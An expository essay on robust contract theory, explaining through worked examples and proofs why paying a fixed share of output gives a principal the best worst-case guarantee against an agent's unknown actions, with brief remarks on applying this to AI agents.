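# Robust contracts for agents of unknown type, and what they imply for rewarding AI agents

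## Contracts, hidden actions and agents of unknown type

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party can use pay to get good work from another whose behaviour it cannot watch. The principal sets the pay and wants the output, and the agent chooses what to do. Examples include employers and workers, regulators and monopolies, and voters and politicians. A contract, or reward schedule, is a rule fixed in advance that sets what the agent receives based on what the principal observes.

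Textbook versions of the theory assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, what each would cost the agent and how likely each result would be, though she may not see which action it takes. Robust contract theory is the study of contracts that still serve her reasonably well when she lacks some of this knowledge. Economists and computer scientists have recently begun to apply it to AI agents, which are software systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf and whose aims and abilities nobody fully specified in advance.

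### Paying for what the principal can see

Carroll (2013), in *Robust Incentives for Effort*, gives the example of a client who hires a consultant to solve a problem and sees only whether a solution arrives. A lazy consultant may stumble on a solution, and a diligent one may fail because the problem is too hard, so the result is an imperfect signal of effort. Yet the client can base payment only on the result. This is the hidden-action problem, or moral hazard. The principal (here, the client) enjoys the output, the agent (the consultant) bears the burden of producing it, and the principal cannot observe the agent's action.

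In the model in *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015), the principal first offers a contract w. The agent knows what actions are available to it and chooses one. This produces a random output y, with probabilities that depend on the action. Finally, the principal pays w(y) and keeps y − w(y), while the agent ends up with w(y) minus the cost c of its action. An action is defined only by its cost and its probability distribution over outputs, because nothing else about it affects either side's payoff. Both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average payoffs.

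Suppose that output can be 0, 60 or 100, and that the principal knows of two actions.

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of 0 | Chance of 60 | Chance of 100 | Mean output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 16 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 64 |
| Idle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Work creates a surplus of 64 − 16 = 48. If the principal could charge the agent money, she could get all of it by selling the agent the whole project for 48 and letting it keep the output. The agent would break even on average by working, and the principal would have her 48 no matter what the agent did next. But if output were 0, the agent would have paid 48 and received nothing. Most of contract theory rules this out by assuming limited liability, the rule that the agent's pay can never fall below a fixed minimum, usually zero. Carroll notes that without this assumption, if the only requirement were that the agent be willing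 to sign, selling the project would be the best contract even for a principal who does not know all of the agent's options.

So the principal has to pay, and she wants a contract under which the agent does best by choosing the action she recommends. Economists call such a contract incentive compatible. (If the agent has private information to report, the term also covers honest reporting.) Suppose for now that work and idle are the only actions, and that the principal pays a bonus of 40 when output is 100 and nothing otherwise. An agent that works collects the bonus with probability 0.4, so its expected pay is 16, which equals its cost of working. It therefore nets zero whether it works or idles. Economists usually assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, which is harmless here because a bonus of 40.01 would break the tie at almost no expense. The agent works and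 the principal earns 64 − 16 = 48, the entire surplus.

With two known actions, the best way to induce the costlier one is to pay only for the output with the highest likelihood ratio, meaning the output whose probability under work is largest relative to its probability under idling. In the example, 60 and 100 tie because idling never produces either. Putting all the pay on 100 is therefore optimal, but any other payments for 60 and 100 that add up to 40 are equally good for the principal. One of these contracts pays 40 for an output of 60 and nothing for 100, so the agent earns less for a better result. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, count such reversals among the known defects of optimal contracts, along with their sensitivity to small errors in the assumed costs and probabilities.

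The odd result reflects a sensible idea, which Carroll (2018) presents as the classical lesson in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*: the principal should reward evidence that the agent did the right thing, whether or not the outcome was good. He also observes that real performance contracts contain no likelihood ratios. To write a contract that used them, the principal would need to know the exact probability of every output under every action, and few principals do.

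### What a type can hide

An agent's type is everything about it that the principal does not know. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a theoretical paper about AI agents, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) describe a type by the actions the agent can carry out, the payoff it gets from each action in each state of the world, its belief about that state, and the source of the further signal it receives before acting. The last two both concern information, so the principal can be ignorant of the agent's preferences, its available actions and its information.

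Preferences are the most familiar of these. Bergemann and colleagues use a simple case in which the principal wants a number a to match an unknown quantity θ and loses (a − θ)². The agent loses (a − θ − b)², so left to itself it would choose θ + b. They call b the agent's bias, and the principal may not know its size or direction.

A principal who doesn't know which actions are available to the agent may fail to consider something the agent can do, or may count on something the agent can't do. Carroll's 2015 model deals with the first case. The principal knows some of the agent's actions and believes that the agent's technology, the full set of actions available to it, may be any set that contains the known ones. Each action in the model is defined partly by its cost, so an unexpectedly low-cost way of getting a result counts as another unknown action.

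Information is harder to include, and Carroll's model mostly leaves it out by having the principal and agent agree on the odds that go with any given action. An auction in his 2018 survey shows how much a mechanism can depend on such agreement. Two bidders each know their own value for an object. With probability one half the two values are independent draws, and otherwise they are identical. The seller offers the object to the higher bidder at the price that bidder reports, which would normally give both bidders a reason to lie. But she also makes each bidder take a bet, which pays the bidder 1 if the two reports match and costs the bidder 1 if they differ. An honest bidder breaks even on average, while a dishonest one is certain to lose because the reports won't match. Both therefore report truthfully, and the seller captures the full value. If the bidders instead put the chance of a match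 at 40 per cent, each expects to lose 0.2 on the bet. The sale itself leaves an honest bidder no profit, so both prefer not to take part.

These kinds of ignorance are difficult to tell apart from the outside. If a principal repeatedly sees output 0, the agent may dislike the work more than she thought, be unable to do it, or have learned that the project is hopeless. Higher pay would help only in the first case.

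### An action nobody thought of

The bonus of 40 earned the principal the largest possible profit. Now suppose that the agent has one more action, which the principal does not know about. It costs the agent nothing and gives output 100 with probability 1 per cent and output 0 otherwise. For instance, the consultant might hand in an old report from another job, hoping that it fits.

This gamble produces almost nothing on average. But an agent that takes it earns an average of 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, while an agent that works earns 16 − 16 = 0, so the agent takes the gamble. The principal then receives 100 with probability 0.01 and pays the agent 40 when she does, so her expected payoff falls from 48 to 0.01 × 60 = 0.6.

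A slightly larger bonus would solve the problem in this example. The original bonus left the agent with no gain from working, so even a slightly better alternative could tempt it away. A bonus of 42 gives a working agent 0.8, which is enough to beat the gamble, and the principal still earns 47.2. Carroll's survey reports general results of this sort by Madarász and Prat and by Carroll and Meng. They show that if the principal's model is wrong only by a small amount ε, she can keep her loss small, on the order of √ε, by giving the agent a little of her profit.

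But the principal has to know how wrong she might be. If the free gamble succeeds 2 per cent of the time, the bonus of 42 fails too, because the agent earns 0.84 from the gamble and chooses it, leaving her with 1.16. Raising the bonus to 60 would cut her payoff to 40 with the known actions alone, and the agent would still prefer a free action that reaches 100 with probability 14 per cent, which would leave her with 5.6. Paying 40 for an output of 60 and nothing for 100 does not help either. The agent would no longer choose the original gamble, but would choose a free action that gives 60 with probability 1 per cent, and she would earn 0.2.

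The same failure can occur without a bonus. Paying the agent a quarter of output also gives it 16 on average for working and earns the principal 48 when she knows every action. If the original gamble is also available, the agent again prefers it, this time for an expected payment of 0.25, which leaves the principal an expected 0.75. In all these contracts, the principal set the pay as low as the known actions allowed. In Carroll's model, the worst case is just as bad when the agent may have only one action unknown to the principal as when it may have many.

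### Judging a contract without knowing the agent

To choose a contract, the principal must weigh each one's results across the types she considers possible. Traditionally, she assigns each type a probability, called a prior, and maximises her expected payoff. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent has the original gamble. The bonus at output 100 is then worth 0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 43.26 to her. The bonus at output 60 is worth 48 whether or not the gamble exists, so she should switch to it. This calculation is easy because she can describe the gamble. She can hardly assign a probability to an action she has not thought of, and Carroll defends his own approach by arguing that technologies may be too abstract for a principal to reason about in this way.

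He instead judges a contract by its guarantee, which is the principal's expected payoff in the worst case over all the types she considers possible. The guarantee is V(w) = inf V(w | A), where A runs over every technology that contains the known actions and V(w | A) is what the principal earns when the agent picks its best action from A. The contract with the highest guarantee is max-min optimal. By this measure the bonus of 40 at output 100 is worth nothing. An agent that takes a free action with a 1 per cent chance of producing 100 leaves the principal an expected 0.6. A 0.1 per cent chance leaves her 0.06, and her payoff approaches zero as the chance shrinks. A positive guarantee still requires some knowledge of what the agent can do. If the principal were not sure that the agent could work, she would have to allow for one that can do nothing at all.

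People often object that no sensible person plans only for the worst. Carroll replies that hardly anyone maximises against a complete prior either, and that a guarantee can be read as a fact about a contract rather than a description of how someone makes decisions. That seems fair, but the criterion may still throw away good opportunities. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes, 2024) gives an example from pricing. A seller who knows only the range of what buyers might pay, and who maximises her worst-case revenue, should charge the lowest price in the range.

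A third criterion takes the ratio of the principal's payoff to the best she could have achieved had she known the agent's type, and selects the contract whose worst-case ratio is highest. With the original gamble present, a fully informed principal would move the bonus to output 60 and still earn 48, so the bonus at 100 achieves a ratio of 0.6/48, or 1.25 per cent. The ratio is most useful when some types are so unproductive that no contract could earn anything from them. Hurwicz and Shapiro, whose 1978 paper Carroll takes to be the earliest in this line, let the agent's effort cost be unknown in a way that allows the achievable surplus to be arbitrarily small. Every profit guarantee is then zero and cannot rank contracts, but the ratio still can. The benchmark varies between papers. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018), for example, compares the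 best simple contract with the best contract of any form when the principal knows all the actions, so its ratio measures how much she loses by using a simple contract rather than how much she loses by not knowing the agent's type.

The choice of criterion matters in practice. Anunrojwong and colleagues studied a seller who knows the average and the maximum of buyers' valuations, and calculated how a pricing rule designed for one criterion performs under another. They considered revenue, the ratio of the actual payoff to the best achievable one, and regret, which is the difference between those two payoffs. The rule with the best worst-case revenue can fall to 75 per cent of the best possible worst-case ratio, and the rule designed for the ratio can fall to 68 per cent of the best possible worst-case revenue. They also found a compromise rule that achieves at least 92 per cent of the best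 possible performance on all three criteria. These results are about prices, and they don't guarantee an equally good compromise for contracts.

For the hidden-action problem, Carroll proposes paying the agent a fixed share of output, chosen to allow for actions the principal doesn't know the agent can take. Other economists propose randomising the contract or letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts. AI agents seem an obvious application for these results. Bergemann and colleagues stress that the behaviour and capabilities of AI systems emerge from training rather than explicit design choices, and that developers find out afterwards what a system can do. Dütting and colleagues suggest basing payment for an AI system that writes marketing campaigns on profit or audience engagement, whereas providers now usually charge by subscription or by the amount of text. They add that AI agents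 have vast and changing sets of actions and challenge the usual assumptions about rationality and commitment. It is also unclear what would count as a reward for an AI agent. Which reward schedule best protects a principal against what she does not know about her agent, and does it still protect her when the agent is an AI system?

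## The case for paying a fixed share of output

Suppose the principal pays half of output to the same agent as before, whose work costs it 16 and produces 64 on average. The agent earns 32 on average by working, and nets 16 after its cost. It may have other actions that the principal has never thought of, but it will choose one only if that also nets it at least 16. Costs are never negative in Carroll's model, so the agent's average pay must then be at least 16. The principal keeps the other half of output, so her expected payoff is also at least 16, whatever else the agent can do.

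Economists call a contract of this form, w(y) = αy, a linear contract. The same reasoning works for any share α. Let A₀ be the set of actions that the principal knows, and let U(w) be the agent's assured payoff, meaning the most it can net from the actions in A₀ under contract w. Extra options can only help the agent, so it always nets at least U(w), and its average pay is at least that high. For every unit that a linear contract pays the agent, the principal keeps (1 − α)/α units. Her guarantee therefore satisfies

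V(w) ≥ (1 − α)/α × U(w).

Except in some degenerate cases, the two sides are equal. Suppose the share is one half and the agent has a free action that produces 100 with a probability slightly above 32 per cent and otherwise produces nothing. The agent prefers this action to working, and the principal gets about 16 on average.

Many other contracts also guarantee the principal a positive payoff, but Carroll proves that none guarantees more than the best linear contract. In his Theorem 1, he assumes that both sides are risk-neutral, that pay can never fall below zero, that the agent's available actions may be any set that contains the known actions, A₀, and that at least one action in A₀ has an average output greater than its cost. He assumes nothing else about the known actions.

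### The proof

The proof starts with an arbitrary contract, finds the worst possible outcome under it, and uses that outcome to build a linear contract that does at least as well. One test case is a contract that pays a bonus only when output is 100. The bonus is set at 63.2, the best size for this kind of contract.

On a graph with average output on the horizontal axis and average pay on the vertical axis, the contract gives the points (0, 0), (60, 0) and (100, 63.2). An action gives each of the three outputs some probability, so its average output and average pay lie in the triangle with those corners. In general, they lie in the convex hull of the contract, the smallest convex shape that contains every point (y, w(y)).

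The agent can net 0.4 × 63.2 − 16 = 9.3 by working, so it will never accept average pay below 9.3. This rules out the bottom of the triangle. In the rest of the triangle, the principal's payoff, which is output minus pay, is lowest where the horizontal line at height 9.3 meets the left edge. Average output there is 14.7 and average pay is 9.3, which leaves her 5.4.

A real agent could end up there. It would need only a free action that produces 100 with probability 14.7 per cent and 0 otherwise, and if the probability were a hair higher the agent would strictly prefer that action to working. So the guarantee of this contract is exactly 5.4. For contracts in general, Carroll shows that V(w) is the smallest value of E[y − w(y)] over all distributions of output for which E[w(y)] ≥ U(w). (He deals separately with the contract that never pays anything, which can be the best choice if the agent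 has a known action that is productive and free.)

Now draw a straight line through the worst point that keeps the whole convex hull on one side. Because the worst point lies on the boundary of the hull, such a line exists. Carroll gets it from the separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result about convex sets. In algebra, there are constants κ and λ, with λ > 0, such that

y − w(y) ≥ κ + λw(y) for every output y, and V(w) = κ + λU(w).

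The inequality sets a lower bound on the principal's payoff that rises with the agent's pay. Averaging both sides over the outcomes of any action the agent might choose shows that her expected payoff is at least κ + λU(w), which is her guarantee. So even a nonlinear contract gets its guarantee from a linear relation between the two payoffs.

The line can also serve as a contract. Replace the inequality with an equality and solve for pay, and the result is

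w′(y) = (y − κ)/(1 + λ).

For the bonus, the line runs along the left edge of the triangle, from (0, 0) to (100, 63.2). A contract that follows this line pays the agent 63.2 per cent of any output. It differs from the bonus only in that an output of 60 earns the agent 37.9 instead of nothing.

The principal gains by paying more. Since w′ pays at least as much as w at every output, the agent's guaranteed payoff cannot fall, and here it rises from 9.3 to 24.5. Under w′ the principal's payoff equals κ + λw′(y) exactly, so her guaranteed payoff rises with the agent's. With κ = 0 and λ = 0.58, hers goes from 5.4 to 14.2. The extra pay makes working more attractive, so any action the agent would prefer to working must now produce much more.

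In other cases the line may not pass through the origin. Then w′ is an affine contract, αy + β, with a constant β that the agent receives even when output is zero. The constant cannot be negative, since w′(0) ≥ w(0) ≥ 0. If it is positive, the principal can drop it, leaving a linear contract. The agent collects β whichever action it chooses, so removing it saves the principal β without changing the agent's behaviour. The linear contract's guarantee varies continuously with α between 0 and 1, so some share gives the highest guarantee, and by the steps above no other contract has a higher one.

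Carroll also gives a shorter proof, which he credits to Lucas Maestri. It takes any contract w and finds the action the agent would choose under w if it had only the known actions. It then compares w with the share that pays the agent the same average amount for that action. Under the bonus of 63.2, the agent would work and earn 25.3 on average, so the matching share is 25.3/64, or 39.5 per cent. If the agent would switch to some unknown action with lower average output under this share, an equally damaging action exists under w. That action has the same cost and average output as the unknown one, but it reproduces the results of work part of the time and otherwise produces nothing. Under w, the agent would prefer it to the known actions, and it would leave the principal no better off than the share would. So w's guarantee is no higher than the share's. Carroll keeps the longer proof in the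 main text because it extends to contracts based on several observables.

Neither argument rules out a nonlinear contract that does as well as the best linear one. But if every known action, apart from doing nothing for free, has some chance of producing every possible output, then every optimal contract is linear. Work in the example can produce 0, 60 or 100, so this condition holds and no bonus scheme will do as well as the best share.

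### Finding the best share

If the agent's best known action has average output E[y] and cost c, a share of α guarantees the principal

(1 − α)/α × (αE[y] − c) = E[y] + c − αE[y] − c/α.

The derivative of the guarantee with respect to α is −E[y] + c/α², which is zero when α = √(c/E[y]). At that share, the guarantee is E[y] + c − 2√(cE[y]), or (√E[y] − √c)².

For work, the robust share is √(16/64) = 1/2, which guarantees the principal an expected payoff of (8 − 4)² = 16. If the agent's only alternative were idling, the smallest share that would get it to work would be c/E[y], or one quarter. The robust share is the square root of that number, so it is larger whenever work has a positive cost and produces more than it costs.

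The bonus needs a separate calculation. With a bonus of b for an output of 100, work nets the agent 0.4b − 16. A free action that produces 100 with probability p earns it pb, so the agent switches once p exceeds 0.4 − 16/b. The guarantee is

(0.4 − 16/b)(100 − b) = 56 − 0.4b − 1600/b.

This is highest when b² = 1600/0.4 = 4000, which makes b about 63.2 and the guarantee about 5.4. A bonus paid only for an output of 60 does even worse. By the same method, its best size is about 49 and its guarantee is 0.8.

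| Contract | Principal's payoff if work and idle are the only actions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 40 at output 100 | 48 | 0 |
| Bonus of 63.2 at output 100 | 38.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of 25% | 48 | 0 |
| Share of 40% | 38.4 | 14.4 |
| Share of 50% | 32 | 16 |
| Share of 75% | 16 | 10.7 |

The bonus of 63.2 and the share of 40 per cent cost the principal almost the same when the agent has only the actions she knows about, but the share guarantees her nearly three times as much. An output of 60 contributes 24 of the 64 units of average output, but the bonus pays nothing for it, so that part of the agent's work gives it no reason to stick to its task.

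When the principal knows of several productive actions, she should build the contract around the one with the largest √E[y] − √c, which may not be the one that creates the most surplus. Suppose the agent could also do thorough work, which costs 36 and produces 96 on average. The surplus would be 60 instead of 48, but √96 − √36 is only 3.8, against 4 for ordinary work. The half share is still best, and under it the agent would choose ordinary work unless it had a better option. Expensive actions give weak guarantees because the agent gains nothing from them until the principal's payment covers their cost.

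### What each assumption does

Because the proof assumes risk neutrality, it can show each action's expected output and expected pay as a single point on the graph. Carroll notes that the method also works when each side maximises the expected value of some known utility function. The straight line then relates the two sides' utilities, so the contract no longer pays a fixed share of the money.

The principal shares output only because of limited liability. Without it, she could sell the agent the project for 48, three times what the half share guarantees her. No contract can guarantee her more than 48, since the agent may have no actions beyond the known ones, which create a surplus of only 48. For any minimum payment m that the agent must receive, the best contract pays m plus a share of output.

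Requiring that the agent expect to gain enough to accept the job has a different effect, because this requirement applies to pay after costs. Suppose the agent insists on an expected payoff of 20, but the half share assures it of only 16. If the principal adds a fixed fee of 4, her guarantee falls to 12. If she instead raises the share to 56.25 per cent, that also assures the agent of 20, and her guarantee is 15.6. The higher share does better because it strengthens the agent's reason to produce, unlike a fixed fee. Carroll proves that raising the share always gives the principal the better guarantee in such cases, so the best contract is still linear.

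The argument depends most on the assumption of richness, which is that whatever contract the principal writes, the agent might have an action that exploits any nonlinearity in it. The proof needs this to put the worst case on the edge of the convex hull. If the only possible unknown action were the free gamble with a 1 per cent chance of 100, the bonus of 42 would earn the principal at least 47.2, far more than any share can guarantee when every action is possible. Carroll says that the result fails if the unknown actions must all be close to known ones.

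Carroll shows that a linear contract is still optimal when the principal knows a lower limit on the cost of producing any given average output, provided that the limit is a convex function. This answers an obvious complaint about the model, that its worst cases always involve output that costs the agent nothing. If the principal also observes things other than output that bear on the cost limit, the best contract is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. Suppose she knows that producing m on average costs at least m²/400. Under the half share, an unknown action can then tempt the agent only if m/2 − m²/400 ≥ 16, so m must be at least 40 and her guarantee rises from 16 to 20. One half happens to remain the best share in this example.

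Finally, the principal must be sure that the agent can do something productive, because her guarantee is a multiple of the agent's assured payoff. She doesn't have to know which action it is. If she knows only that the agent has one of several sets of actions, the theorem still holds with the lowest assured payoff among them. The guarantee also requires that the agent have no unknown actions that it enjoys too much for their own sake, since a large enough private benefit would outweigh any share of output.

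### Earlier arguments for linear contracts

Economists wanted an explanation for linear contracts long before 2015, because such contracts are common in practice but rarely optimal in textbook models. Several earlier papers had arrived at linear pay for quite different reasons.

In *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain Under Incomplete Information* (1977; journal version 1978), Hurwicz and Shapiro considered a landlord and a sharecropper. Producing a crop of y costs the sharecropper ay², and the landlord does not know a. If the sharecropper keeps a share k of the crop, the sharecropper produces k/(2a), which leaves the landlord k(1 − k)/(2a). The landlord's gain is highest at k = 1/2, whatever a is, and is then 1/(8a), half of the most that the land could yield after costs, 1/(4a). A landlord who knew a could get nearly all of that 1/(4a) with a payment schedule designed for that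 sharecropper.

Hurwicz and Shapiro proved that when the landlord doesn't know a, the even split is the only schedule that achieves the best possible worst-case ratio to the fully informed optimum, even when schedules can have kinks and jumps. But the half comes from the quadratic cost. They found that if the landlord can put a bound on a, or if cost rises with a different power of output, some other schedule is at least as good for every sharecropper and better for some. In the running example, Carroll's share is a half for a different reason, which is that work costs a quarter of what it produces. If it cost a ninth, the share would be a third. Carroll's 2013 letter gives an example with that ratio, in which a known action costs 10 and yields 90, so the share is one third and the guarantee is 40.

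*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) gives the best-known explanation. It studies an agent that acts repeatedly and whose risk aversion does not depend on its wealth. The best contract pays a fixed amount for each event of a given kind, so total pay depends on how often each kind occurred and not on the order. If the principal sees only a total such as profit, pay is linear in that total. With a bonus for reaching an annual target, by contrast, an agent that has already reached it by October can coast, and one that has no hope of reaching it can give up.

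Holmstrom and Milgrom attributed their result partly to richness, meaning that an agent with many possible strategies can exploit a complicated contract. Carroll thinks the result comes instead from the model's unchanging conditions. The agent's attitude to risk does not change with its wealth and the situation never changes, so the best incentives from any date onward are the same regardless of what has happened so far. With the same incentives at every date, total pay is a linear function of output. Carroll's reading seems right, and Holmstrom and Milgrom came close to conceding it. In a passage he quotes, they wrote that robustness probably explains why linear rules are popular, but that their model did not make the point as well as they would like and that perhaps no traditional Bayesian model could.

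Richness plays a more direct part in *Managerial Incentives* (Diamond 1995), the working version of a 1998 article. Managers must make an effort, but they also choose between strategies that take about the same effort. The principal wants to pay for results that indicate effort, but she also wants the manager's pay to move in line with her own profit, so that the manager chooses well. Diamond showed that as the cost of effort shrinks relative to the sums at stake, the best contract approaches a linear one. The result requires the manager to have as many ways of shifting the odds between outcomes as the principal has of varying relative pay. If the manager has fewer, the principal can use the remaining freedom in setting pay to reward signs of effort without distorting any choice. Diamond concluded that paying managers for beating their industry is a mistake when choices matter much more than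 effort, because a manager can alter how closely the firm's results follow the industry's and will give up profit to do so.

Diamond also considered an agent that can take any fair gamble, meaning that it can change the odds of different outputs in any way that leaves average output unchanged. Suppose that it produces 16 on average without effort, and 64 with effort that costs it 16. The principal can induce effort by paying the agent a third of output, which costs 21.3 on average. A bonus of 33.3 for the maximum output of 100 also induces effort at the same average cost, because the agent will gamble until every result is either 0 or 100. A bonus for an output of exactly 60 costs slightly more, 22.7 on average. Diamond proved that no other contract that induces effort costs less than the linear one, though some, like the bonus for 100, cost the same.

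In Carroll's model, the bonus at 100 does worse than the linear contract. Diamond's principal knows that the agent can turn 60s into a mixture of 0s and 100s, so an agent that works loses nothing under the bonus. Carroll's principal doesn't know which gambles the agent has. If it has none, a result of 60 earns it nothing, so working is worth less to it. If it has a gamble that takes no effort, it has no need to work. She has to allow for both possibilities at once. The case for the linear contract is therefore stronger when the principal doesn't know which gambles are available than when she knows that all of them are.

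Chassang's *Calibrated Incentive Contracts* (2011) came closest to Carroll's argument. Chassang studied a principal who hires an agent to make a series of investments, and designed dynamic contracts that approximate the payoffs from simple benchmark contracts, which are attractive but would violate limited liability. These dynamic contracts' performance bounds hold for any process that generates the returns. According to Carroll, the 2013 published version includes the same lower bound of (1 − α)/α times the agent's assured payoff, and a proof that linear contracts are optimal by the worst-case ratio in one class of environments. Chassang did not have a way to turn any nonlinear contract into a better linear one.

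Dütting and colleagues describe a more recent variant in which the principal knows every action, its cost and its average output, but not the odds behind the average. Linear contracts again have the best guarantee. Both sides' payoffs under a linear contract depend only on average output, so the odds she doesn't know cannot affect her payoff.

In *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, Carroll and Meng (2016) found that linear pay is not optimal when output is effort plus a random shock and the agent sees the shock before deciding how hard to work. The principal in their model knows the cost of effort, the average shock and the worst possible shock, but not the rest of the shock's distribution. A linear contract gets the same effort from the agent whatever the shock, but it also pays for very low outputs that an agent making that effort would never produce. The principal can get the same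 effort for less money by paying nothing up to some threshold and a fixed rate above it. This works because the agent can choose only how much effort to make. If it could also choose how risky its output was, as in Carroll's 2015 model, it could profit from the bend in the contract at the threshold. If the principal also knows an upper limit on the shock, even a contract that gets constant effort is no longer optimal. Robustness therefore leads to linear pay only if the agent is also free to reshape the distribution of output.

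### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Carroll's theorem holds even if the principal allows for only one unknown action, because one can do as much damage as many. This is Carroll's first reply to the usual objection, which is that the principal is protecting herself against an absurdly capable agent.

This reply addresses the number of unknown actions, but the objection is about what those actions could be. The one extra action can still be anything, including a free action that produces half as much as costly work. A principal who finds that implausible would do better to use what she knows about costs. In the earlier example, the cost limit raised her guarantee by a quarter, and the contract stayed linear.

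Carroll also replies that real people who write contracts may be unable to describe their problem precisely, let alone solve it, and may settle for a contract that works reasonably well across a range of rough models. He compares this to Herbert Simon's satisficing, which means looking for a good enough option instead of the best one. Such a person would want to know which contracts come with guarantees, and linear contracts provide the best guarantees while requiring very little knowledge.

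This is a reasonable defence of linear contracts, but a weaker one of the particular share in the theorem. A principal who wants a good enough guarantee has no reason to insist on the highest. In the table, cutting the share from 50 to 40 per cent lowers her guarantee from 16 to 14.4 and raises her payoff from 32 to 38.4 if the agent has no actions she doesn't know about. Many people would accept that trade, but pure worst-case reasoning rules it out. Cutting the share to 25 per cent would earn her 48 in the same case but leave her with no guarantee.

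Many economic models assume that the principal knows everything about the agent, then restrict her to linear contracts to keep the mathematics simple. Carroll warns that his theorem does not justify this restriction, because the best linear contract for such a principal (25 per cent here) is generally not the robust one. The restriction can also reduce her earnings. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, the best linear contract earns 3 and the best contract of any kind earns 3.5. In the worst case, with n possible actions, the best contract earns nearly n times as much as the best linear one.

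Carroll points out that the guarantee is also pessimistic because the worst technology depends on the contract. He proves that if the robust share is above zero, then for any technology the agent might have, some contract would earn the principal more than her guarantee by at least a fixed margin. For example, the agent that holds her to 16 under the half share has a free action that produces about 32. If she knew about that action, she could pay almost nothing and keep nearly all of the 32. Carroll shows that offering the agent a menu of ordinary contracts would not raise her guarantee, but he suggests that choosing the contract at random might.

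## Describing types that cannot be listed

The half share suits a principal who knows one useful thing the agent can do and nothing about what else it can do. Most principals know more. A client may know that nobody can solve her problem in an afternoon, or what a certain kind of consultant delivers on average, even though she can't list all the ways consultants might spend their time.

She can use such knowledge without listing the types. She writes down the facts she trusts, considers the set T of all types that fit them, and picks the contract with the highest guarantee over T.

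The principal never has to list the types in T, because she can find the worst case for each contract by proof, as Carroll did. Adding a correct assumption about the agent removes types from T, so it can only raise her guarantee or leave it unchanged. But if the assumption is wrong, it may remove the type of the agent she actually hired, and the guarantee then doesn't apply to that agent.

The facts also affect the shape of the best contract. Carroll shows that a share of output is still optimal when T changes if combining any action whatever with some of the existing actions of any technology in T always gives another technology in T. This condition fails when the principal expects only small variations on known actions. It also fails when she knows that good results are never free, but a separate proof shows that a share of output is still optimal in that case.

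### Limits on what results can cost

In Carroll's Theorem 2, the principal observes several quantities, z₁ to zₖ, and output is one of them. She knows some of the agent's actions, as before. She also knows a floor b on costs: any action that produces the averages E[z] costs the agent at least b(E[z]), where b is a convex function. The agent may have any other actions that respect the floor. Carroll proves that some contract of the form

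w(z) = α₁z₁ + … + αₖzₖ + β

has the highest guarantee. The weights can be negative, in which case the constant β may be needed to keep pay from falling below zero.

Suppose the client can see whether the consultant comes to her site, and knows that coming costs the consultant at least 15. The work she knows about includes a visit, so travel accounts for 15 of its cost of 16. If she pays only for output, this knowledge does not help her, because the consultant might have a free action that involves staying at home. Her best guarantee is still 16. If she instead refunds the 15 for travel and pays a seventh of the output left after subtracting the refund, her guarantee rises to 36.

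The refund turns the problem into the original one with smaller numbers. Work has a net output of 64 − 15 = 49 and a remaining cost of 16 − 15 = 1, so the best share is √(1/49), or one seventh, and the guarantee is (7 − 1)² = 36. The client still needs to pay a share, because a consultant paid only for visiting could turn up and do nothing. Paying expenses plus commission is common in practice, and here it is the best contract of any form.

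The proof fits a flat surface between two curved ones. Let w be any contract that guarantees the principal V and the agent U. An unknown action with averages z̄ can tempt the agent if its average pay exceeds b(z̄) + U, and it leaves the principal with less than V if its average pay exceeds z̄₁ − V, where z̄₁ is its average output. No possible action can do both, or w would not guarantee V. So average pay under w never exceeds the larger of these two amounts, which Carroll calls t(z̄).

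Since b is convex, t is convex as well. The separating hyperplane theorem then provides a flat surface that lies on or above w and on or below t. That surface is the new contract. It pays at least as much as w for every result, so the agent's assured payoff does not fall. It also stays below t, so an action that tempts the agent away from the known ones must leave the principal with at least V. (Carroll needs an extra argument for ties.)

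The observables can include functions of output, so the theorem can support contracts that are not linear in output. In Carroll's example, the principal sees only output but knows that any action costs at least h(E[y]) − κVar(y), for some convex function h and constant κ, so erratic results may cost less than dependable ones. Because variance depends on the average of y², she can treat y² as a second observable. The theorem then gives her a contract that is affine in y and y², and therefore quadratic in output. A principal who knows how cost varies with risk may thus have reason not to pay a fixed share of output.

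### Knowing averages but not odds

A principal may know what the agent can do but not how the results will vary. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* gives an example with six possible outputs (1, 1.1, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2) and four actions. The best contract pays about 3.93 for an output of 5, about 2.04 for 5.1 and nothing for 5.2. Hardly any principal could estimate the odds of such similar outputs well enough to rely on these payments.

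In Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen's variant, she therefore relies only on the cost and average output of every action. In the running example, she would know that work costs 16 and produces 64 on average, but the output might be 60 nine times out of ten and 100 one time in ten. Under the bonus of 40 for an output of 100, an agent that worked would earn only 4 on average, so it would idle. If she instead pays a quarter of output, the agent earns an average of 16 for working and she keeps an average of 48, whatever the odds.

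The best contract is again linear, but the share is a quarter rather than a half, because the principal no longer has to protect herself against unknown actions. She would choose the same share if she knew the odds and could use only linear contracts. So this result, unlike Carroll's, justifies the contract that economists get when they consider only linear ones for convenience, provided that the principal knows the costs and averages but not the odds.

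There is a short proof. Take any contract w and suppose that every action leads to either 0 or the highest possible output, with odds that give the right average. Only two of w's payments then matter, so w has the same effect as the straight line through them. The line earns the principal the same amount under any odds with the same average, so w cannot guarantee her more than the line earns. If the line slopes upwards, she can improve on it by dropping any constant payment, which leaves a linear contract. If it slopes downwards, it rewards the agent for producing less, and she would do at least as well by paying nothing. The original proof is longer and also uses a third output, but Zuo (2026) points out in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* that the two extreme outputs are enough.

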